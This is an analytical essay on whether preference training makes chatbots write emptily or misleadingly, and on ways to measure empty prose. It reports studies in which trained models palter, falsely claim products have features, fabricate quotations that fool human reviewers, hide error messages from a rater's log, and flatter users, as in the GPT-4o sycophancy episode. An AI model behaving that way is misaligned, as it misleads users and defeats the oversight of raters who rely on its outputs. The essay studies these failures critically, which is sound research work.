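For vagueness, by contrast, the problem seems to lie with the reward model. Human raters chose vague answers much less often than the reward models did, but the experiment made vagueness unusually easy to notice because raters compared two versions of one answer and had to explain their choice. In ordinary preference data, two answers may differ in accuracy, tone, layout and length at once, and a vague answer can win because it is friendlier or contains fewer mistakes. A reward model trained on such data may therefore fail to learn that raters dislike vagueness.

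It is less clear that people would reject a pseudo-profound sentence in an otherwise useful answer. Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' research found some depth in such sentences, but they didn't choose between answers. A direct test could end the advice about coffee with either "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence" or a useful sentence of the same length, and see which version people and reward models choose. If people chose the useful ending and reward models chose the other, the problem would be in the models. If both chose the line about silence, collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the reward models prefer it more reliably.

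## Does preference training make models write more emptily?

A reward model's preference for vague answers affects users only if training on its scores changes what a chatbot writes. In "Machine Bullshit", Liang and colleagues looked for such a change by giving two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the same questions before and after preference training. They counted how many answers contained each of four faults: empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading with true statements), weasel words and unverified claims. All four became more common, but paltering and unverified claims increased most. The feedback used in training came from a language model, not from people.

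### A chatbot in a shop

Most of the evidence comes from Marketplace, a set of 1,200 invented shopping conversations. In each one, a customer has to choose between three products and insists on one feature. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer may see only the prices. Sometimes the list doesn't mention the feature the customer wants, or no product has it, so an honest chatbot has to disappoint the customer.

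In one conversation, the customer wants a television with an OLED screen. The chatbot's list gives no panel type for options A and B, and option C has an LED panel. Before the training, Llama-2-7b explained this and offered to look for other televisions, but afterward it wrote that A and B "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

Liang and colleagues present the second answer as an example of empty rhetoric. The answer is misleading, but it isn't empty under the working definition, because deep blacks are a well-known selling point of OLED screens and the customer would probably conclude that A or B has one. The study's count of empty rhetoric therefore includes some misleading text, which is worse than empty text.

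The table shows how much more common each fault became. BullshitEval is a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a chatbot plays one of 100 roles, such as a financial adviser or a car salesperson.

| Test | Empty rhetoric | Weasel words | Paltering | Unverified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | +39.8 | +26.8 | +57.8 | +55.6 |
| BullshitEval | +9.4 | +9.9 | +7.9 | +9.4 |
| Political questions | +6.1 | +9.8 | +4.1 | +4.2 |

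Liang and colleagues write these figures with a percent sign, but their charts show shares of answers, so the figures are probably percentage points. If so, about 40 more answers in every hundred on Marketplace contained empty rhetoric. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of the trained model's answers getting the top rating of 5, an increase of 48 percentage points if that figure is read the same way.

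The 6-point rise on political questions is the study's best sign that empty language spread beyond sales talk. The models were apparently trained only on shopping, and most BullshitEval roles also involve recommending something, but political questions don't involve selling anything.

These are counts of answers with at least one fault, and Liang and colleagues don't adjust them for length. A judge with a 10% chance of flagging each sentence would flag 41% of five-sentence answers and 65% of ten-sentence answers, even if the longer answers were no emptier. Some of the answers printed in the paper got longer after the training and others got shorter, so it is hard to guess how much length affected the counts. The judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and people applying the same labels often disagreed with one another.

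### The trained models made more definite claims

Liang and colleagues also controlled what information the chatbot had about the cheapest product. In a third of 3,600 scenarios the product had the required feature, in a third it lacked it, and in a third the list didn't include this information. When the information was missing, the share of Llama-3-8b's responses claiming that the feature was present rose from 20.9% before the training to 84.5% afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Llama-2-7b changed similarly.

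This is nearly the opposite of becoming vague. When Llama-3-8b lacked the information, it expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of cases before the training and in only 9.7% afterwards. "Yes, it has a HEPA filter" is a definite claim that the customer can check by opening the vacuum cleaner. A false "yes" probably pleases a shopper more than fine phrasing does. Someone who asks how to live with grief doesn't want a yes-or-no answer, so training on such questions might reward fine phrasing instead, but we can't tell from this experiment.

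### Who supplied the human feedback?

The same team had trained these models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, in place of human raters. It played the customer, decided what to buy, and chose which of two chatbots had given better service. The training set contained 10,000 such choices. The before-and-after comparison therefore shows the effect of training a chatbot on a Llama model's choices, and people might have rewarded different answers.

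It is also unclear how much preference training the models had already had. Their "before" answers are polite, orderly and full of offers of further help, which suggests the models weren't base models. If the team started from Meta's chat versions, which had already been through preference training, the experiment measured the effect of an extra round on a narrow task.

*RLHS* reports a smaller experiment in which 200 real people each shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Both versions had learned from a simulated customer's ratings, using the same training algorithm. The first version's ratings came straight after the conversation, and the second's came after the simulated customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

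Right after the conversation, participants gave the two versions almost identical ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. They then learned whether the product they had bought had the feature they needed. The first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

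The participants didn't prefer the more misleading chatbot at first, but they failed to mark it down. Failing to penalize misleading answers is a lesser fault than preferring them, but it still gives a reward model no signal that favors honesty. The comparison also shows that preference training doesn't have to make a chatbot mislead customers, because the result depended on what the raters knew when they gave their ratings.

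### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained models had become confused about the products or had stopped caring about what they knew. They compared each model's claims with its effective beliefs, meaning the probability it gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question. They summarise the comparison in the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, p, and its claim about the statement, y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a yes-or-no claim, the correlation is

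r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of "yes" claims. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows three ways it could answer questions about them.

| Claims about the four statements | r | BI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
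| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the average belief is 0.85 for the "yes" claims and 0.25 for the "no" claims. The difference is 0.6, σ is about 0.304 and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5, which gives r ≈ 0.99. In the second row, both averages are 0.55, so the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. The third model lies consistently and gets the same low index as the honest one. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters, but it means that a low index doesn't show that a model is honest.

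On Marketplace, the index rose by 0.285 after the training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

The index needs explicit claims, so it can't be calculated for a chatbot that writes only sentences like the one about silence. It also can't be calculated for a chatbot that says "yes" to everything, because without any "no" claims there is no average belief to put in the second half of the formula, and r is undefined. This is a problem because a salesperson who says "yes" to every question without looking at the list is about as indifferent to truth as anyone can be, and the trained models were moving toward that behavior.

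An appendix to the July 2025 version of the paper applies the index to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but its table also contains a mistake. For GPT-4o-mini, the table gives r as −0.48 and BI as 0.952, but 1 − 0.48 is 0.52. For GPT-4o, it gives −0.13 and 0.987, but 1 − 0.13 is 0.87. Either the correlations or the indices are wrong, and all six pairs would agree if every r were divided by ten.

The statements in this test are drawbacks that the chatbot ought to disclose, such as a fund's high risks. If −0.48 is right, GPT-4o-mini tended not to disclose the drawbacks it was surest of, which looks more like concealment than indifference, but if 0.952 is right, its disclosures were almost unrelated to its beliefs. The p-values don't settle which is right, since the same ones appear in the text for two different comparisons. The Marketplace result can't contain this error, because an index calculated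 from correlations ten times too small would always lie between 0.9 and 1 and could never rise by 0.285.

### Did empty rhetoric cost the customers anything?

To see which faults did the most harm, Liang and colleagues gave each shopping decision a score. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. They then used a linear regression to estimate how the score differed when an answer contained each fault, holding the other three constant.

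| Fault in the answer | Difference in score before training | Difference in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering harmed customers the most after the training. The difference of −0.89 is nearly as large as the gap between the best possible purchase and no purchase. Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm. Its figure is slightly positive and more than two standard errors from zero, so customers who read some empty rhetoric did, if anything, a little better. The rhetoric may not have caused this, because the regression only compares the answers the chatbot happened to give, and perhaps the chatbot used more empty rhetoric when a product had the feature.

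The shoppers were probably simulated as well. Liang and colleagues calculate the scores from the evaluators' decisions, and they took their setup from *RLHS*, where the evaluator was normally Llama-3.1-70B. A language model may be better than a tired person at finding the one relevant fact in a paragraph of praise.

Even if real shoppers behaved the same way, the result might not carry over to advice or research. A shopper needs one fact and a price, and the chatbot can supply both while also claiming that the television "captivates everyone". But somebody who asks how to sleep better and gets only the line about silence has received empty text instead of advice.

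The scoring also understates how harmful it can be to learn nothing. A shopper who learns nothing can keep their money and score 0, but a patient who learns nothing may stay ill. The score also doesn't count wasted time or false confidence. For example, a student who reads an empty summary of a research field may think they have understood it and stop reading.

### Raters who can't see everything

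*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically how training can produce misleading answers that no rater asked for, when raters see only part of what a system does. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Unless the rater is suspicious enough, they will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training will teach the assistant to hide errors.

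Let G be the true value of what the assistant did, and let G_obs be the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary preference training learns G_obs and favours whatever behaviour makes it highest on average. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

They then name two faults, each judged against another way the assistant could behave. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better on average and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the assistant less, but the true value of its work falls. Their example is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser is well informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next step.

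Their theorem compares the behaviour that training favours with the truly best behaviour. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't truly best, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't look best to them. Under these assumptions, the trained assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻. The trained assistant has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the best one, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

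Lang and colleagues don't discuss empty language. A rater can see every word of a chatbot's answer but may be unable to tell whether an obscure sentence contains an insight. Suppose the advice about coffee is clearly worth 1 to the user, and the line about silence is actually worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance that the line contains an insight worth 2, and that it is otherwise worthless, expects it to be worth 1.2 and picks it. A more sceptical rater, who puts the chance at 40%, expects 0.8 and picks the advice about coffee. Training would push the chatbot towards or away from such lines depending on which rater it learned from.

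This makes Sperber's account of gurus relevant to training, since a guru's admirers assume that a sentence they can't follow must be deep. Overjustification is closer to needless length, which takes up the reader's time to make an answer look thorough. But the theorem only covers cases where the behaviour that looks best already differs from the behaviour that is best. It doesn't show how often that happens or how much damage it does.

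### More convincing when wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first good evidence that preference training can make errors harder for people to catch. Its models had about 7 billion parameters and are now of historical interest, but people judged their outputs. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

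For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly tried a couple of simple tests themselves.

After the training, people approved the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. Reviewers accepted 70.2% of wrong reading answers from the model trained on general preferences, up from 46.7%. With the other reward model, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for wrong programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct work, the work became more correct, and the remaining errors fooled people much less often. This suggests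 that the cause was the flawed reward rather than the training algorithm.

The change in the reading answers fits poorly with the idea that preference training favours empty prose. Before the training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers. In one case, it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After the training, it argued consistently and supported its case with selective or invented quotations.

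On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, training replaced vague text with specific text that was wrong. The untrained model's argument included the claim that publishers would have "more money to invest in their operations". The trained model produced quotations with figures in the billions of dollars and the names of economists. Wen and colleagues classify these quotations as fabricated. A reviewer wrote "Agree!" and mentioned the statistics.

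These reviewers had a passage and a question with a right answer, so they looked for evidence, and the model learned to produce text that resembled it. Raters who look for wisdom may similarly teach a model to produce text that resembles wisdom, but neither this experiment nor the shop experiment tested that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example from a chatbot in public use is the GPT-4o update that led ChatGPT to affirm a user who felt like a god and a prophet. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

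The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

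OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the other results were good. A company that doesn't test for emptiness could miss it in the same way, particularly if users liked the empty writing.

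This case shows that ratings from real users can contribute to a fault in a major product. It is weaker evidence about cause than the experiments, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The fault was sycophancy, which is different from emptiness. The case also doesn't show that all preference training encourages flattery, since OpenAI said another reward signal had been restraining flattery.

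### Could something else make models write this way?

A model's instructions can change its prose without any training. In BullshitEval, Liang and colleagues told models to reason step by step before answering, and the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers with empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 points. Empty rhetoric and paltering became more common in the other models too, though most of them used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning may have led to more elaborate answers with more room for padding.

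Instructions to serve both the user and an institution with competing interests had a more uniform effect, making all four faults more common. GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric rose by 16.0 points, and unverified claims rose by about 26 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the political questions, adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%.

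For comparison, preference training raised Llama-3-8b's rate on BullshitEval by 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a few words of instruction can evidently change the rate as much as a round of training. OpenAI's response to the sycophancy problem is consistent with this. Its first fix was a new set of instructions, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to change both training and instructions.

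The roles that prompts assign also matter. One BullshitEval prompt tells the model it is a car salesperson trying to sell a red car with engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini called the car "definitely eye-catching", as a human salesperson might. The roles were the same before and after training, so they can't explain why the rates rose, but they may explain why there was so much sales talk for the training to amplify.

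The model may also be imitating its training data, either the base model's web text or the examples used in instruction fine-tuning. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If an existing model pads its answers with solemn phrases, a new model trained on those answers can learn to use such phrases even if no rater prefers them.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare one current model as a base model, after instruction fine-tuning and after preference training. They could ask each version the same questions about sleep, grief or a change of career, without asking it to sell anything. The base model would need a few sample exchanges in its prompt to get it to answer. Graders who didn't know which version had written an answer would restate it in plain words, and the researchers would compare answers of similar length.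 If the answers were already empty after fine-tuning, the raters in preference training would not be the main cause. If they became empty only after preference training, the researchers could repeat that stage with a different reward and see whether the emptiness went away.

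## Can emptiness be measured from the words alone?

That experiment would need people to restate hundreds of answers in plain words, which is slow. A program that calculated emptiness from the text would be much faster, and researchers have many candidate methods, from counting long words to file compression. Most of these measure something that often accompanies empty writing, such as jargon or repetition, and simple examples show where they go wrong.

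### Counting kinds of words

The simplest measure is the share of words that appear on a list of jargon or buzzwords. It would probably catch "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", but it doesn't show whether a technical word has a purpose. Half the words in "Minimise adenosine antagonism before sleep onset" are technical, yet the sentence is practical advice to avoid caffeine before bed. The measure would also miss "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence", which is empty but contains no jargon.

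Readability formulas miss that line too. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The line about silence has 10 words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 6, which is about right for an 11-year-old.

Concreteness norms are ratings that people have given to thousands of single words, from abstract ones like "justice" to concrete ones like "spoon". A program averages the ratings of the words in a text. This average can distinguish concrete writing from abstract writing, but it can't distinguish good abstract writing from bad, since Thomas's quotations and template sentences had almost the same average. Specificity scores count details such as names, numbers and dates, or check whether a text uses "spaniel" where it could have used "animal". The coffee answer would score higher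 than the line about silence. But the invented quotations that Wen and colleagues' model learned to write would also score high, because they are full of references to economists and billions of dollars.

Other measures estimate how dense a text's content is. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) uses lexical density, the number of content words per clause. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses idea density, which approximates the number of propositions per word. To calculate idea density, a program counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusts the count for some common combinations, and divides by the total number of words. Here are both measures for two familiar sentences, calculated by hand without the adjustments.

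| Sentence | Lexical density | Idea density |
|---|---|---|
| "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." | 6 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| "Have your last coffee at least six hours before you go to bed." | About 3 | 7/13 = 0.54 |

The random sentence is denser by both measures. Scrambling its words wouldn't change its idea density, as long as the program gave each word the same part-of-speech label as before.

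### Repetition and predictability

Padding often repeats itself, and compression software makes files smaller by exploiting repetition. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, used the common program gzip to calculate

R = compressed size / original size

A low R means the text has many regular patterns. Among texts of about 480 words, those by language models had a lower average R than those by people. The models' texts also became more compressible as they went on, while the compressibility of the human texts levelled off. But the highest R values came from documents that the researchers made by drawing words at random, so a developer who treated a high R as a sign of substance would rank those documents first. Hadad and colleagues don't treat R this way, and they warn that the descriptive statistics they report alongside compression aren't proxies for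 semantic quality.

Some developers use repetition to recognise worthless documents. *propella-1* (2026), a system for labelling documents that might become training data, rates information density on a five-level scale. The lowest level, "empty", covers documents that are mostly repetition and meaningless content, such as spam and template-filled pages. This is sensible for cleaning up web text, but a paragraph of varied buzzwords repeats very little, so the system would still have to detect that it was meaningless.

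A language model can detect a subtler kind of redundancy, because it can predict stock phrases even when they occur only once. If the model gives the next token a probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses these probabilities to compress solutions to competition mathematics problems. Predictable phrases such as "Let us consider" take few bits. When a model rewrote the solutions as succinctly as possible, a typical one shrank from about 2,100 characters to 590. Its compressed size fell by only about half, and so rose from 5.3% of the text's length to 9.5%.

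This works well for mathematics, where the rewritten solution still has to solve the problem. In general, however, a text can be hard to predict either because it contains new information or because its words don't belong together. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* treats less predictable text as denser, whereas Shaib and colleagues treat higher average uncertainty about the next token, calculated with the old model GPT-2, as a sign of lower density.

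### Counting claims

Counting a text's claims comes closer to the working definition of emptiness. Fact-checking programs already do part of this. They use a language model to split an answer into short subclaims, check each one against a source, and report the share that the source supports as the answer's factual precision.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, show how easily a model can inflate this score. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. The researchers found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% without providing any substantial knowledge. Their remedy gives each subclaim a weight for informativeness:

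weight = −log P(subclaim | trivial truths)

The trivial truths are statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists". A subclaim that is 99% likely given those truths has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of about 3. The program then selects the set of subclaims with the highest total weight in which none implies another. In tests on biographies, adding obvious or repeated statements could make a corrupted biography score higher than a clean one under the ordinary method, but not under CORE.

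Splitting a claim into subclaims also needs rules. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks that the subclaims cover everything in the original and don't duplicate one another. For example, "California and New York implemented plastic bag bans" should produce two subclaims, one for each state.

To see how such a count might work on chatbot answers, compare two invented paragraphs of exactly 60 words. The first is empty:

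> Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence. Rest matters, and it touches every part of life. When we sleep well, we feel rested. When we sleep badly, we feel tired. True rest begins within. The night belongs to everyone, yet each person meets it alone. To sleep deeply is to rest deeply, and deep rest renews us.

The second uses the caffeine trial from the start of this report:

> Caffeine can keep you awake long after you take it. In one trial, people who took 400 mg eight hours before bed lay awake about 21 minutes longer than when they took it twelve hours before. A 100 mg dose had no significant effect. If you drink four cups a day, it's best to finish by mid-morning. One cup after lunch is probably fine.

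The empty paragraph contains ten subclaims. Four of its seven sentences make one each, and the other three make two each. The specific paragraph contains only five, one per sentence.

| Step | Empty paragraph | Specific paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Split into subclaims | 10 | 5 |
| Remove repetitions | 9 | 4 |
| Remove trivial truths | 4 | 4 |
| Remove subclaims that nobody can restate | 0 | 4 |

In the empty paragraph, "deep rest renews us" repeats the point about feeling rested after a good night's sleep. Five other subclaims are trivial, such as the one about feeling tired after a bad night. In the specific paragraph, the opening sentence is removed because the trial result already implies it.

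At this point the two paragraphs are tied. The four claims left in the empty one are the line about silence, the line "True rest begins within", and the two halves of the sentence about the night. None is a repetition or an obvious truth, and CORE might even give them high weights because they don't follow from anything trivial. A fact-checker would probably find no source that supports them, but it would find none for an invented trial either, so it couldn't tell an empty sentence from a false one.

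Only the last step separates the paragraphs, and it requires someone to attempt a restatement. The result depends on how generous that person is. A reader who accepts "relaxing helps you sleep" as a restatement of "True rest begins within" would count one claim in the empty paragraph. Claim counting therefore works well for removing padding and platitudes, but with pseudo-profound sentences it relies on a judgment about meaning.

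### The BS-meter

Researchers can also give a program examples of good and bad text and let it find the differences, instead of choosing a feature to count. *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,000 articles from the science journal *Nature*. It also gave ChatGPT-4o the titles of real articles and had it write its own versions, following the journal's instructions to authors. Since ChatGPT had no results to report, it produced fabricated data, unconnected arguments and long vague passages. The fabricated data fit Frankfurt's definition of bullshit but aren't empty.

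The researchers trained two classifiers to tell the groups apart, one using word frequencies and the other using words in context. Each outputs a confidence level. The BS-meter takes the logarithm of the gap between each confidence level and certainty, converts it into a score, and averages the two scores. It then places the result on a scale from 0 (like *Nature*) to 100 (like ChatGPT), where 50 means the text is equally similar to both.

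Trevisan and colleagues then tried the meter on other kinds of text. The manifestos of British political parties from 1945 to 2005 averaged 49.36, and transcripts of everyday British speech averaged 9.40. A second test used David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which are so pointless that even the people doing them can't justify them. Fifty texts that the researchers associated with such jobs, including mission statements and chief executives' biographies, averaged 52.47. Fifty others, including repair instructions and biographies of engineers, averaged 28.87. The paper's averages for the five types of job imply different overall averages, about 46 and 26, but the gap is similar in size and in the same direction.

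The manifestos were all written before ChatGPT existed, so the meter does more than detect AI-written text. But it may still be detecting a style that ChatGPT shares with manifestos and mission statements, or just differences between genres. Trevisan and colleagues summarise their first result as "politicians talk like ChatGPT", yet the average manifesto scored just below the midpoint. The speech results are odder. Family conversation doesn't sound much like *Nature*, but a program trained on only two kinds of text has to place it somewhere between them.

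The training texts differ in so many ways at once that they can't show whether the classifiers respond to substance. An early version of the word classifier recognised *Nature* articles by the word "figure", which the researchers then removed. Both finished classifiers were 100% accurate on texts like those they were trained on, but this shows only that the two groups are easy to tell apart.

Some useful texts also scored highly, including a car insurer's advice on changing oil, a private clinic's first-aid advice and a building supplier's guide to building a wall. An AI detector gave the guide an 84% probability of being AI-written. If the guide's instructions are correct, it isn't empty, even if an AI wrote it. The revised version of the paper concedes that the meter reliably detects some patterns of language use, but not necessarily what those patterns reflect. A better training set would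 use the same writer throughout. For example, ChatGPT could write some articles from real results and others from only a title.

### Can editors and programs agree on "slop"?

Shaib and colleagues started with human judgments instead. "Slop" is a popular name for low-quality AI-generated text, and they asked 19 people who worked in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define it. They sorted the answers into three themes:

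- **Information utility** covers density and relevance.
- **Information quality** covers factual accuracy and bias.
- **Style quality** covers structure, coherence and tone, including repetition, wordiness and needlessly complex words.

Low density and irrelevance are the kinds of slop closest to emptiness. The guide's example of irrelevance is telling someone who asks how to improve a marathon time that running is good for the heart. That answer meets the fourth condition of the working definition because its claim is unconnected to the question. Many other kinds of slop, such as made-up quotations, aren't empty.

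Three professional copy-editors then marked news articles and short answers to search queries. Before marking each text, they said whether it was slop overall. On the texts all three read, agreement between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed much more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's.

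The editors' agreement on low density was 0.55 on Gwet's AC₁, a measure better suited to rare labels, but most of that agreement came from two editors who rarely used the label. Those two agreed with each other at 0.94, and at least one of them applied the label to only 7% of the texts. The third editor seems to have applied it to about half of the texts, and agreed with the other two at only 0.23 and 0.30. Even with a written guide and several rounds of discussion, these professional editors evidently had different thresholds for judging that a text said too little.

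Even so, the marks were somewhat related to the overall verdicts. Irrelevance, low density and poor tone best predicted whether an editor would call a text slop.

Automatic measures predicted the verdicts poorly. Shaib and colleagues tried word statistics, readability, compression and grammatical features such as the depth of a sentence's structure. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen slop text above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. Two models that used only grammatical features did best, at 0.64 and 0.68, but even these would put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. LLM judges given the editors' guide did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, while people labeled about a third, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero.

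No program can predict labels well when the people who gave them disagree so much, so these results don't prove that the measures are useless for detecting emptiness. A fairer test would use the narrower question of whether anyone can restate a passage, provided that people agreed more often on the answers.

### Recognisable phrases and missing content

Many readers feel they can recognise chatbot prose, partly because the same phrases recur. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found the word "unspoken" in about 15% of the model responses it examined. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, argues that repeated phrasing and low information density have a common cause.

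Massaro compared a memoir written by ChatGPT with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography. For each text, he divided the number of different four-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. The result was 0.99 for Adams, who almost never repeated four words in a row, and 0.76 for ChatGPT. He also compared two mixed collections of about eight million words each. The result was 0.89 for the one written by humans and 0.69 for the one written by language models. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the models' collection and 870 times in the human one.

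This is good evidence of a recognisable style. To infer content from phrasing, Massaro assumes that identical sequences of words make identical claims and different sequences make different claims, which he calls a "coarse assumption". Both parts of the assumption fail. "One of the most dangerous roads in Peru" and "one of the most common causes of insomnia" share their first four words but make unrelated claims. "When we sleep well, we feel rested" and "deep rest renews us" have no words in common but make almost the same claim.

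Massaro's own figures give a reason not to equate repetition with poor writing. Samuel Beckett's *Lessness*, a deliberately repetitive literary work, scored 0.42 on the same measure, lower than any of the models' texts, though it is by far the shortest text in the comparison.

The findings on vocabulary are also mixed. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises earlier studies that found a narrower vocabulary and fewer content words in model text. But in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the models' texts had more variety within short stretches, averaging 42.99 compared with 38.49 for the human texts. Both results can be true if a chatbot varies its words within an answer but repeats phrases across answers. A reader would notice this repetition over hundreds of answers but might miss it in a single one.

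An editor could remove every "unspoken" and "one of the most" from a chatbot's answer without adding any claims. A developer who penalised those phrases would probably get fresher prose, but the chatbot could still write empty sentences using other words.

### One text, two questions

Repetitive text can also be what a reader needs. If someone says their kitchen smells of gas, a good answer might be "Don't touch the light switch. Don't touch any switches. Get out, then phone the gas emergency line." This answer repeats itself, uses simple words and is easy for a language model to predict. The empty sentence "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" has no repeated words and a high idea density.

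Better word lists or a stronger language model would remove some of these errors, but not all of them, because emptiness depends partly on the question. The remark that a dolphin rests only half its brain at a time helps someone who asks how dolphins sleep without drowning, but not someone who asks how to sleep better. A measure that uses only the answer has to give the remark the same score in both cases.

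These measures can still save people work. A developer could use claim counts to find padded answers and phrase counts to find stale ones, then have people read the answers that stand out. The readers should also check some of the others, since a pseudo-profound answer may have an ordinary score. To judge the answers, a grader needs at least the question, and may also need to see what happens when someone changes the text or tries to use it.

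## Can emptiness be exposed by changing a text or putting it to use?

The simplest change is to add or remove a "not". Cohen defines one kind of bullshit as unclarity that nobody can clear up, and he reports this test for it, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. The reader checks whether the change makes the statement more or less plausible. If its plausibility stays the same, Cohen says, the reader hasn't grasped any force in the statement.

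The table puts two sentences from earlier sections through this change and three others.

| Change | Empty sentence | Meaningful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence." | "Caffeine can keep you awake long after you take it." |
| Negate it | "Sleep is not a conversation between the self and its silence." | "Caffeine can't keep you awake long after you take it." |
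| Swap nouns | "Sleep is a conversation between the heart and its shadow." | "Chamomile can keep you awake long after you take it." |
| Restate it plainly | "Relax before bed"? | "Coffee in the afternoon can keep you up at night." |
| Change the question to "Should I buy a firmer mattress?" | Fits as well as before | Beside the point |

### Adding "not"

Few people who have drunk coffee in the evening would believe the negated caffeine sentence, but the negated line about silence sounds about as wise as the original.

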